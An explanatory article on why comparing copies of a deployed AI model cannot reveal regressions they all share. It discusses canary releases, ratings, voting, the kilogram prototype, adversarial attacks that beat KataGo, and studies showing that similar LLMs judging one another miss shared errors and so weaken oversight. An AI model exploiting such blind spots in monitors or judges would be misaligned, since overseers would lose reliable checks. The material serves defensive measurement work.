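# Detecting regressions shared by every deployed copy of an AI model

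## Why comparing copies cannot reveal a fault they all share

A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to generate text. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to these models, and each runs many copies of the same model at once because one copy couldn't keep up with demand. A replica is one copy together with the software that serves it, and a fleet is all the replicas that serve a product at a given time.

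Companies constantly install new versions of their AI models, edit the instructions a model receives before each conversation, and rewrite code to make it faster or cheaper to run. Occasionally a change makes the system worse at something it did before, which engineers call a regression. A shared regression affects every deployed copy by about the same amount, while a local fault affects only some copies or some requests.

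The usual way to find a bad machine in a large group is peer comparison, which compares each replica with the others running at the same time. The method is simple because it requires neither known correct answers nor stored records. It works well for local faults but cannot detect a regression that all the replicas share, however much data is collected.

### How one model becomes a fleet

Modern models are too large for a single accelerator, the kind of chip that does their arithmetic. *Tackling the Data-Parallel Load Balancing Bottleneck in LLM Serving* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which a provider splits the model across a group of chips and duplicates that group to make tens to hundreds of replicas. A router spreads incoming requests across the replicas. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives the group size for the Claude models as tens of chips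 or more.

Every replica loads the same weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, so if a new set of weights is worse at arithmetic, every replica is too. Replicas of one product also share a harness, meaning the software around the model: the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's words), the tools, the memory handling and the default settings. A single badly written sentence in the system prompt therefore affects all of them at once. They also share the serving code, which turns the model's raw probabilities into words, and often run on the same type of chip. The replicas call the same outside tools as well. If a search engine starts returning poorer pages, every replica that uses it gives poorer answers, even if the AI company has changed nothing.

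Copies of a model don't always run on the same hardware. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and holds all three to what it calls strict equivalence standards. A bug on one kind of chip therefore affects only some copies. A routing mistake in August 2025 was also local, and at first affected about 0.8% of requests to one Claude model.

Routing affects how comparable two replicas are. In the production system behind *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026), the router first picks the few least busy replicas, then chooses the one among them likely to hold the most reusable work from earlier requests with the same opening text. Most active replicas handle similar numbers of requests per minute, which makes them easier to compare. But when load is low, the router concentrates requests on fewer replicas, so one replica's recent work may differ from its neighbour's.

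### What subtraction removes

Give replica *i* a score at time *t*, say the percentage of tasks it gets right, and split the score into parts:

x(i,t) = q + c(t) + d(i,t) + noise

Here q is the quality the system started with. The shared shift c(t) is the same for every replica, and the local shift d(i,t) belongs to replica *i* alone. Let the local shifts average zero across the fleet, since otherwise a constant could move from d to c without changing any score. Now subtract one replica from another at the same moment:

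x(i,t) − x(j,t) = d(i,t) − d(j,t) + noise

Both q and c have gone. They were in both scores, so they cancelled, and they would have cancelled just the same if c had been −1 or −50. Subtract instead the score that the same replica had at an earlier time 0:

x(i,t) − x(i,0) = c(t) − c(0) + d(i,t) − d(i,0) + noise

This time q cancels and the change in c remains. Averaging over the fleet removes the local shifts and reduces the noise, which gives a more accurate estimate of the shared change.

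Four replicas are enough to show the effect.

| | Replica 1 | Replica 2 | Replica 3 | Replica 4 | Mean | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 82 | 81 | 83 | 82 | 82 | 2 |
| After a shared regression | 74 | 73 | 75 | 74 | 74 | 2 |
| After a local fault | 82 | 81 | 83 | 50 | 74 | 33 |

The shared regression lowers the mean by 8 points, to 74, but leaves the replicas' ranking and the gaps between them unchanged. An alarm that fires when a replica's score differs from the others by three points would therefore not fire. The same alarm would fire immediately for the local fault, which also produces a mean of 74.

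A mean of 74 indicates a regression only if we know it was previously 82. If the copies were measured for the first time today, 74 could be the normal quality of a mediocre system. Comparing copies with each other discards the mean. But even the mean can't reveal a regression without an earlier measurement or a standard to compare it with.

Comparing a thousand replicas would measure the local shifts very precisely but still leave c, the shift they all share, undetermined. More sophisticated methods, such as clustering or outlier detection, have the same limitation if they use only the differences between replicas at one time.

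Voting fails in a related way. *Reliable Remote Inference from Unreliable Components* (2026) analyses a test that runs one computation on two replicas and accepts the result if they agree. Let p be the chance that a single replica goes wrong, and P(e) the chance of each particular error e. With probability θ the two replicas suffer the same fault, and otherwise their faults are independent. The test then accepts a wrong result with probability

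θ·p + (1 − θ)·ΣP(e)²

where the sum runs over all the possible errors. Take an invented case: p is 1%, spread evenly over 100 different errors. With θ at zero, two replicas agree on a wrong result once in a million runs. Raise θ to 0.1 and it happens about once in a thousand. With θ at 1 it happens once in a hundred, which is what a single replica would have managed with no test at all. Adding a third or a tenth replica shrinks only the second term.

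The paper's remedy is to put replicas in separate fault domains, on different parts of the hardware, so that one defect does not affect them all. This is sensible for chip errors, but it cannot help with a defect in the weights, because copies of one model have the same weights by definition.

### Why a canary release works, and when it stops working

Software companies rarely update all their servers at once. They first send a small share of the traffic to the new version and compare it with the old one, a practice called canarying. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in Google's handbook on running large services, calls the part of the service that receives the change the canary and the rest the control.

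Suppose the new version is s points worse. While only the canary runs it, that loss is a local shift, present in some replicas and absent from the rest:

mean of canary − mean of control = −s + noise

When only replica 1 runs the new version, the four replicas score 74, 81, 83 and 82. Replica 1, the canary, is 8 points below the average of the others, so peer comparison easily finds the regression. After the rollout finishes, the scores are 74, 73, 75 and 74, and the gap is gone. Replica 1 still runs the same software, but no replica runs the old version, so the drop s has moved from the difference term d into the common term c.

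The method is powerful within that window. In Google's worked example, a faulty version that fails 20% of its requests receives 5% of the traffic. The overall error rate is then only 1%, which might pass for ordinary noise, but a breakdown by version makes the fault obvious. Davidovič and Beyer (2018), in *Canary Analysis Service*, describe Google's automated system for making this comparison, which evaluates hundreds of thousands of production changes a day and in practice needs at least five minutes of data for each. It tests whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the control, and Davidovič and Beyer state that it does not try to establish absolute health.

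A shared regression can still get past a canary. Davidovič and Beyer give example checks such as crash rates and error ratios, which may not change when a model starts giving worse advice. A canary for a model therefore needs some measure of the answers themselves. Small losses can also accumulate. If each comparison can reliably detect only drops of two points or more, ten releases in a row that each lose one point may all pass, leaving the fleet ten points down.

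A third source of shared faults is outside the release. Canary and control may use the same databases, networks and other services, and Google warns that the two can "change in tandem". If a search tool they both use deteriorates, both scores drop and the gap between them stays at zero. Google advises also watching absolute measures, such as a service-quality target that operators set in advance.

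### A worse system or harder requests

Once the rollout is complete, the new version can only be compared with records of the old one. Google's chapter calls this a before/after evaluation and describes it as risky, because time is one of the biggest sources of change in any measurement. For example, evaluating a Monday release this way compares a working day with a weekend, when people may use the service quite differently.

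The score model needs one more term to express this. Let h(t) be the difficulty of the requests that arrive at time t:

x(i,t) = q + c(t) + d(i,t) − h(t) + noise

A comparison with last month's live traffic yields the change in c minus the change in h, and the scores alone cannot separate the two. Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of short requests and 60% of long ones. If 27% of requests are long, it succeeds about 82% of the time. If users grow more ambitious and 53% of requests are long, it succeeds about 74% of the time. This is the same 8-point fall as in the table, even though the model is as good as before. The opposite error is also possible. If users learn to avoid tasks the model has become worse at, the change in its success rate will understate the regression.

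Running two versions side by side avoids this difficulty, provided the router assigns requests at random, because h is then the same for both groups and cancels. But comparing peers cancels anything they share, so the comparison is robust to a changing workload and also hides a shared regression. To remove h but keep c, an operator has to keep the inputs fixed. The simplest way is to run the same test tasks repeatedly, so that a change in score cannot come from a change in the tasks.

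Google's chapter notes that artificial load may not resemble real traffic and that some regressions appear only during events nobody thought to include in the fixed inputs. An alternative is teeing, which sends a copy of each live request to a second system but returns only the serving system's answer to the user. If the second system is an old version, both versions receive the same real requests, and the shared shift still shows up as a difference between them. However, the old version has to keep running for as long as anyone wants the comparison, on chips that could be serving customers. Teeing is also harder when the two systems share a cache or when a request changes something in the outside world. For example, an agent could send the same email twice.

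### What can serve as a reference

A reference is whatever a current measurement is compared with. The comparison cancels out anything the reference and the fleet have in common, so a useful reference must not share the fault being looked for. Possible references differ considerably in cost and in which faults they can reveal.

- Correct answers. A mathematics problem with a known solution, or a programming task with tests that the code must pass, gives a mark that does not depend on any replica. But they exist only for tasks that somebody can mark.
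- Stored scores. These cost almost nothing to keep, and they turn a level into a change. They are worthless if the tasks, the marking or the settings have moved in the meantime.
- A frozen copy, meaning an earlier version of the system that the operator keeps unchanged. It can answer today's requests as well as last year's, which no table of old scores can do. The freeze has to cover everything, though. Old weights on new serving code suffer from every bug in the new serving code, and the subtraction hides those bugs again.
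- An independent system, such as another company's model. It shares less with the fleet, so less cancels. On the other hand, a widening gap between two systems that both change does not reveal which of them moved, a weakness that also affects ratings computed from contests between models.
- Real outcomes: whether the code still runs a month later, whether the customer's problem went away. This is closest to what people care about. It is also slow, and it brings the changing workload straight back in.

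Any of these can itself shift over time. The longest experience with that problem comes from a field far from software.

### The kilogram and its copies

From 1889 to 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of one platinum-iridium cylinder, the international prototype. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) kept it in a vault with its official copies, eventually six of them. Other copies went to member countries as national prototypes. Every weighing compared one cylinder with another, so every result was a difference between two masses.

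*The SI unit of mass* (Davis, 2003) recounts the periodic comparisons. In the first round, between 1899 and 1911, the Bureau judged 25 cylinders against the average of a group that agreed among themselves, without using the international prototype. This was purely a peer comparison. Apart from one badly damaged cylinder, only two had changed by as much as 50 micrograms (µg, millionths of a gram). From such results, Charles Édouard Guillaume, the Bureau's director, concluded in the 1920s that the definition would be stable to one part in a hundred million, or 10 µg, for 10,000 years.

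The third round, from 1988 to 1992, was less reassuring. The Bureau compared the official copies and one other cylinder with the international prototype. Six of the seven had gained mass relative to it since their first calibration, most of them by about 50 µg in a hundred years. Apparently, 22 of the 27 other cylinders in the exercise had also gained mass relative to the prototype.

The copies may have gained mass, or the prototype may have lost some. The weighings were consistent with both explanations, and nobody had a plausible mechanism for a steady change in either direction. Davis also could not exclude the possibility that the whole ensemble was drifting together. If every cylinder had lost a further 100 µg, the differences between them would have been the same. By definition, the prototype weighed exactly one kilogram whatever happened to it. In a recommendation (CIPM, 1993), the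 committee that supervises the Bureau wrote of the "fundamental impossibility" of drawing definite conclusions about long-term stability from these results, and urged laboratories to develop independent methods.

The Bureau's working standards, one level below the prototype, did later drift together. After 1992 the prototype went back into its safe for two decades, and the Bureau used these standards to calibrate other people's weights. It compared the standards with one another and used the ones that seemed steadiest to correct the ones that had moved most. In 2013 it estimated the uncertainty of the resulting mass unit at 7 µg. When staff took out the prototype in 2014 and checked the unit against it, the unit was off by 35 µg.

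*Calibration campaign in anticipation of the kg redefinition* (Stock, 2015) reports that every working standard had lost between 18 and 88 µg. The Bureau had noticed the relative drift within the set, "but not the common drift". In the notation above, its staff had tracked d for 22 years without detecting the drift in c. The most heavily used standards had lost the most mass, which pointed to wear. The supervising committee's record, CIPM (2015), notes that the Bureau would update calibration certificates it had issued from 2003 to 2013.

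In this episode the prototype served as a frozen copy. It exposed the drift in the working standards because it had sat unused while they wore down. It had moved by an average of only 1 µg relative to the official copies, which had been kept in the same safe, so the earlier divergence had not continued. That agreement could not rule out a drift common to all seven.

The Bureau's remedy was to make its standards wear unequally. *Overview of mass calibration work and maintenance of BIPM working standards* (Stock, 2021) describes the system the Bureau introduced in 2015. Six standards are each used four to ten times a year, three are used once a year, and another three are used once every five years. Wear on the most-used standards now appears as a difference from those used less often.

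Resting the reference cylinders protected them from one shared fault but not another, because dirt settles on unused cylinders too. When the Bureau cleaned the five-yearly standards, they lost 9 µg. Assuming the everyday standards had collected a similar film, it estimated a correction of 1.8 µg a year and informed its customers in February 2021.

To solve this problem, the international conference that decides on units replaced the reference cylinder with a constant of nature. Its resolution, CGPM (2018), fixed the Planck constant, which comes from quantum physics, at 6.626 070 15 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds and defined the kilogram through it from 20 May 2019. The mass of the old prototype now has to be measured like that of any other object. At the time of the change it was one kilogram, with an uncertainty of one part in a hundred million.

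The *Guide to the Consensus Value of the kilogram* (2025), from the CCM, the advisory committee on mass, describes two kinds of experiment that connect the Planck constant to a piece of metal. A Kibble balance weighs an object against an electromagnetic force that depends on the constant. The X-ray crystal density method adds up the masses of the atoms in a nearly perfect silicon sphere. Neither needs another kilogram for comparison, so a drift common to all the cylinders would no longer cancel out.

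Measuring a mass absolutely is much harder than measuring the difference between two masses. The Bureau's balances compare two cylinders with a standard deviation of about 1 µg, whereas the new experiments' results differed so much that the committee now uses their average, with a standard uncertainty of 20 µg. The CCM's *Calculation of the Consensus Value for the Kilogram 2026* (2026) puts the old prototype at 12 µg below 1 kilogram, a difference well within that uncertainty and so consistent with no change. The adjustment was 7 µg before the latest revision, but the CCM attributes such movements to changes in the experiments, not in the metal. An outside reference makes it possible in principle to determine whether the prototype has drifted, but the reference is not yet precise enough to do so.

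## Ratings and votes among copies of a model

Much of what people ask of an AI model, such as poems or advice, can't be checked against a list of correct answers, and human judges are slow and expensive. Two common workarounds compare models with each other instead. One runs contests between models and calculates ratings from the wins. The other asks many copies the same question and trusts the answer that most of them give. Both can miss a fault that all the participants share.

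### Ratings have no natural zero

In a pairwise contest, two models answer the same prompt and a person, or another model, picks the better answer. The standard way to turn many such results into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each contestant a rating R. On the scale familiar from chess, the chance that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400))

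The formula uses only the difference between the ratings. Suppose three versions of a model have the ratings in the first row below, and a bad change to the serving code then lowers each one by 300 points.

| | A | B | C | A beats B | A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,200 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 64% | 76% |
| After | 900 | 800 | 700 | 64% | 76% |

The predictions are identical, so no set of games among A, B and C can distinguish the two rows. In practice, the software that fits the ratings has to set a zero point, usually by a convention such as making the average 1,100, so after the regression it would print the first row again. Games between copies of a single version are even less informative, because each copy wins about half its games both before and after the fault.

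Ratings regain a fixed scale if the current system plays a frozen copy whose rating is permanently set at 1,000. If the system used to win 64% of those games and now wins 50%, its rating has fallen from 1,100 to 1,000. The frozen copy has to be close in strength, though. Against one 1,200 points weaker, the same 100-point loss lowers the win rate only from 99.90% to 99.82%. By the usual standards of statistical testing, detecting the first drop would take about 200 games before the change and 200 after, while detecting the second would take roughly 36,000 each time.

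The developer of KataGo, an open-source program that plays Go, told users in *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*, posting as lightvector, that the project arbitrarily sets zero at random play and that only differences between ratings mean anything. KataGo's best networks were then rated about 13,200, based on a long chain of comparisons between neighbouring versions. Lightvector explained that a gap of 1,150 points means winning 3 to 1 against players who win 3 to 1 against others, and so on for six steps. Such a gap implies odds of about 750 to 1, but it does not mean that anyone measured them. Because each rating depends on earlier ones in the chain, new games between two very old networks can move every later rating by 50 points without changing anyone's opinion of the current networks.

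Epoch AI, a research group, has the same problem with its Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. Here the opponents are tests. The model's expected score on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply the score rises as capability passes difficulty. Add 10 to every C and every D, and no expected score changes. Epoch removes the ambiguity in two steps. During fitting it forces the difficulties to sum to zero and the slopes to multiply to one. It then shifts and stretches the result so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes out at exactly 130 and GPT-5 at exactly 150. It needs two anchors because a scale needs a unit as well as a zero.

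The anchors set the numbers on the scale, but a decline is visible only because the benchmarks and the old scores don't change. If a company's new version does worse on the same tests, its estimated capability drops relative to models whose results are already recorded. A fall from 150 to 145, for instance, would lower the expected score on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, from 72% to 48%. But if Epoch reran every model, including the anchors, with a bug that made every test harder by the same amount, the fit would still put the anchors at 130 and 150 and leave the other models where they were. The benchmarks would appear to be more difficult instead.

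### What KataGo's ratings missed

Ratings can measure average strength well and still miss a serious weakness. KataGo learned Go by playing against itself, and its ratings come from games among the project's own networks.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an outside opponent, the adversary, by having it play against fixed KataGo networks. The adversary could obtain a network's evaluation of any position but had no access to the weights, and it faced stronger versions of KataGo as it improved. Its training took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

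KataGo looks ahead before it moves, and examining more positions makes it stronger. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions a move, which Wang and colleagues estimate makes it much stronger than the best humans, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. When KataGo examined ten million, which takes over an hour a move on high-end home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

Yet the adversary is bad at Go, and amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by steering the game towards large ring-shaped groups of stones, which KataGo misjudges. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a game it lost, so its confidence did not reveal the weakness either.

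Bradley-Terry ratings cannot fit these results, because a single number per player cannot represent a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the amateurs and the amateurs beat the adversary. A 97.3% win rate would put the adversary about 620 points above KataGo. Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo's rating at 4,500 with much less search than it had in those games, on a scale where the top human stood at 3,845. The adversary would therefore need a rating above 5,100, and the amateurs would need higher ratings still.

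Games among KataGo's recent networks had not exposed the weakness because those networks shared it and none had learned to exploit it. The attack also worked on a network from about a quarter of the way through training, though not on a very early one. The weakness was therefore a long-standing flaw rather than a regression, and a frozen copy from the year before would not have exposed it, because comparison with an old version can only reveal what has changed since the operator froze it.

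Other Go programs trained in a similar way had the flaw too. The adversary had not practiced against them, but it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the technique from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

Defences added since then have stopped the known attackers but failed against new ones. In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of the training games from the problem positions. The original adversary then lost all 50 of its games against a network from May 2023. After further training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against the same network, even though KataGo was searching more deeply than before.

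In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers against each of three defences: KataGo's continued training on adversarial positions, nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of neural network called a vision transformer.

| Defended system | New attacker's win rate | Positions KataGo-style search examined per move |
|---|---|---|
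| KataGo, December 2023 | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences increased the computation needed for attacks, and deeper search helped in some cases. The attacker with the 81% win rate won only 4% of games when the system searched 4,096 positions, although another attacker won 42% against the same system at 65,536. Since changing the type of network did not remove the flaw, Tseng and colleagues suspect that it comes from self-play, in which a program only plays opponents that reason as it does. According to KataGo's website, the project has been moving to transformers in 2026, but on this evidence the change is unlikely to remove the flaw.

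Outside opponents also help measure ordinary strength, since games between KataGo networks cannot measure the gap between KataGo and a human. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Some analysts had suggested that a human might need six stones. Three games are not much evidence, and Shin was not confident that he could beat KataGo consistently with two stones.

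### The floor under a majority vote

Voting works very well when copies make errors independently. If each copy answers a yes-or-no question wrongly 20% of the time, a majority vote among three copies is wrong 10.4% of the time, among nine copies 2%, and among 25 copies less than 0.04%.

Now suppose that with probability q every copy gives the same wrong answer, and that otherwise each errs independently with probability p. Write H(n, p) for the chance that most of n independent copies are wrong. The majority's error rate is

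q + (1 − q)·H(n, p)

With p below one half, extra copies shrink only the second term, as in the two-replica test described earlier, so the error rate can never fall below q. With q at 5% and p at 20%:

| Copies voting | 1 | 3 | 9 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority is wrong | 24% | 14.9% | 6.9% | 5.04% |

A shared cause need not make every copy fail. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more general model, in which each copy errs with probability r when the shared cause is present. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that in models of this kind, as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the probability of a situation in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If the shared cause raises each copy's error rate to 40%, enough votes will still produce the right answer. At 70%, voting increases the error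 rate, and a majority of nine is wrong 90% of the time.

Voting is therefore worthwhile when independent errors are the main problem. In the table, it removes almost four fifths of the errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) cites earlier work in which sampling several lines of reasoning from a model and voting on the answer improved accuracy on reasoning tasks with discrete answers.

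Agreement is much less useful as a measure of quality. In the example, if q rises from 5% to 15%, each copy's error rate rises from 24% to 32%, but the share of questions on which two copies agree also rises, from 70% to 73%. An operator who used agreement to measure quality would think the system had improved.

If p rises to 30% instead, while q stays at 5%, each copy is wrong 33.5% of the time and agreement falls to 60%. Comparison with a stored record of past agreement would reveal that drop. The error rate of a 25-copy majority, however, would rise only from 5.0% to 6.7%. This is good for users of the voted system, but anyone who tests only the voted answers will underestimate how much the model has deteriorated.

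### How often models make the same mistake

The size of the shared error depends on the task and can be very large. In the closest experiment to polling a fleet, Fortuna and Bertalanič tested teams of 2 to 30 samples from a single model. They gave 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate, and collected 2.51 million answers.

Fortuna and Bertalanič measured each answer's error in powers of ten and split it into the model's average error on that question, which all its samples share, and the sample's deviation from that average. For the median model, the shared part made up 90.6% of the variance in the errors, and averaging samples can reduce only the deviations. Teams of thirty samples cut the error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single sample. If the samples had been unbiased on each question, the teams would have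 cut it by 74–79%.

A standard formula gives the effective number of independent voters among n copies as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between two copies' errors across the questions. When ρ is 0.906, thirty copies are equivalent to 1.1 independent voters.

The copies were wrong in the same direction on the same questions without influencing one another, since they answered separately and their individual deviations were almost uncorrelated. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let them see one another's answers and revise over three rounds, the spread within a team shrank by 93%, but the shared error fell by only 0.9%. These were small models on a task where single answers were often off by a factor of a hundred, so the 90.6% figure should not be applied to, say, arithmetic in a current commercial model.

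Mixing models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. The average was 60% across 71 models on one leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. It was 42% across 349 models on another, where random choice would give 13%. Models agreed more often if they came from the same company or were more accurate. The link with accuracy remained after Kim and colleagues controlled for company, and for architecture and size where they had the data.

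Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a different measure. Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so Goel and colleagues subtract the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A similarity of zero means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy, compared each with models from other developers in its band, and found that similarity rose with accuracy. Both studies used multiple-choice tests and models that are now old. But if the trend has continued, another company's model has become a less independent check as models have improved.

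*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how such overlap can weaken a majority vote. On its benchmark, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

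Changing the voting rule can recover part of the loss when some mistakes are worse than others. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, analysed 174,384 votes by 28 models on four yes-or-no tests. Adjusting the number of votes needed for approval to reflect how serious each kind of mistake was lowered their measure of loss from 60.25 to 52.50. This makes better use of the votes but doesn't remove the errors the models share.

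### Judges with the same blind spots

Shared errors also distort contests and tests graded by a model. A judge without an answer key marks a mistake as correct if it would have made the same one. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

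Goel and colleagues tested whether this favouritism extends beyond a judge's own family. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the solutions, and the researchers measured each model's true accuracy on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% for Llama-3.1-70B, which is from another company. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%, so the judge had ranked them in the wrong order. All nine judges tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy.

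When an AI company uses one copy of its model to mark the others, the judge is as similar as possible to the models it marks. If a faulty update makes every copy give the same false answer, the judge is likely to accept it, and the score may not change. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating the error estimates for each pairing of model and judge against known correct answers. The company has to repeat that calibration after every update that the judge and the judged models share.

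## Anthropic, August 2025: faults on part of the fleet

In August and early September 2025, three separate faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Each affected only part of Anthropic's fleet, so healthy and faulty replicas ran side by side for weeks. Comparing the replicas could in principle have exposed all three faults, but Anthropic found them by following up complaints from users.

The table uses the dates that Anthropic gave in its postmortem. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are the small, medium and large Claude models.

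| Fault | Models and dates | Comparison that would have exposed it | Comparison that would have shown nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests went to servers meant for long ones | Sonnet 4, from August 5; fix began September 4 | Long-context servers with ordinary servers, on short requests | One long-context server with another |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, August 25–28; Sonnet 4, August 25 to September 2 | Anthropic's own TPU servers with the same model on Amazon's or Google's cloud | One of those TPU servers with another |
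| Faulty selection of likely words | Haiku 3.5, August 26 to September 4; apparently Opus 3, until September 12; possibly Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own TPU servers with the same model on Amazon's or Google's cloud | Two of those TPU servers under similar load |

### Short requests on long-context servers

A context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In August 2025 Anthropic was preparing a version of Sonnet 4 with a window of a million tokens and had separate servers for it. On August 5 its router began sending some ordinary short requests to those servers, which gave worse answers. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29 a routine change to the router's load balancing increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

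About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message misrouted. A low error rate can reach that many people. If each request goes astray independently with probability f, someone who sends m requests is affected at least once with probability

1 − (1 − f)^m

If misroutings were independent, the chance of at least one would pass 30% after 45 requests at a rate of 0.8%, and after three requests at 16%. But a conversation that had reached the wrong server usually stayed there. Some users therefore got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing.

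Comparing requests of the same type across the two pools of servers would have exposed the fault. Long-context servers normally receive longer and perhaps harder requests, so a lower average there could seem normal. Customers can use Claude through Anthropic's own API (its interface for outside programs), Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Comparing these platforms might also have exposed the fault when misrouting peaked, because misrouting never exceeded 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

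### Corrupted text from one group of servers

On August 25 Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on the TPU servers behind its own API. A speed optimization then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in some answers to English questions, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The servers shared the configuration, so comparing them with one another would have shown no difference, but Bedrock and Vertex AI did not have the problem.

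Stray characters can also be detected without any peers for comparison, because a healthy model almost never puts Thai into an English answer. If the fault affected one answer in 10,000, benchmark scores would not visibly change, but a simple search through a million answers would find about a hundred cases. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Syntax errors are harder to use this way because healthy models make them too.

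In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the programmer Simon Willison quoted Anthropic's early notice about Opus 4.1. According to the notice, an update to the serving software had degraded the model's quality for 56.5 hours, ending on August 28. By then, Anthropic had reversed the update for Opus 4.1 and found the same problem in Opus 4. Judging by the dates, this was the corruption fault, which continued on Sonnet 4 for another five days. Once two models had deteriorated after the same update, it would have made sense to check every other model that received it.

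### How the most probable token disappeared

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and code called a sampler picks one at random according to those probabilities. To avoid nonsense, Anthropic's sampler chooses from only the most probable tokens, enough to reach a combined probability that is typically 99% or 99.9%. Finding them requires top-k selection, which returns the k most probable tokens. Exact selection is slow when the probabilities are spread over many chips, so Anthropic used a faster, approximate method.

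Chern, Hechtman and colleagues (2022), in *TPU-KNN*, described the algorithm. It divides the candidates into L bins and keeps only the best one in each. A second step can then sort the survivors. A candidate is lost only if a better one lands in its bin, so if candidates land at random, the one ranked j survives with probability

((L − 1) / L)^(j − 1)

The default target in JAX, the Google software library that includes the method, is to find 95% of the true top k. When k is 40, that takes roughly 780 bins. With 780 bins, the 40th candidate survives 95.1% of the time and the second 99.9%. The first always survives, because no other candidate in its bin can rank higher. The approximation should therefore lose mainly unlikely tokens, which hardly affect the text. It can still be slow. In an example from *Faster Approximate Top-K* (2025), which concerns a different use of top-k inside a model,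 it took nine times as long as the matrix multiplication before it.

The code running on Anthropic's chips didn't always meet this guarantee. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU code sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature, the setting for randomness, was zero, and they added a workaround. The cause was a mismatch in precision. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, could convert some steps to 32 bits to save time. Two steps could then produce different answers about which token was the most probable. For example, one step might use a probability of 0.4005 as the cutoff, while another rounds the same probability to 16 bits and gets 0.4004. The token would then fall below the cutoff and be dropped.

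On August 26, 2025 (Anthropic also gives August 25), new sampling code fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround. But the workaround had been hiding a second bug, in the compiled version of approximate top-k. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), it sometimes returned completely wrong results, which could leave out the most probable token. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 90%, 6%, 3% and 1%. If the first is missing, the second rises from 6% to 60%, and the model writes a token it would normally rarely choose.

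The bug was hard to diagnose because its appearance depended on unrelated details, such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Engineers eventually isolated the bug in a small program whose correct results on ordinary processors (CPUs) served as the reference. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

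TPU servers that ran the same compiled program with similar batch sizes would have failed about equally often. A router that balances load also tends to even out batch sizes, which makes the faulty servers look more alike. Testing the same prompts at different batch sizes could have shown a difference even among these servers.

Similar faults are common in open-source serving software. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 70 resolved cases from two popular programs, vLLM and SGLang, in which answers got worse without any error message. About 19% came from limited numerical precision, with no mistake in the program's logic. In roughly half the cases, developers compared the program with another implementation of the same model. One vLLM bug lowered Gemma 3's accuracy on a benchmark by nearly 30%, and developers misdiagnosed it for months.

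### How an average hides a fault in 0.8% of requests

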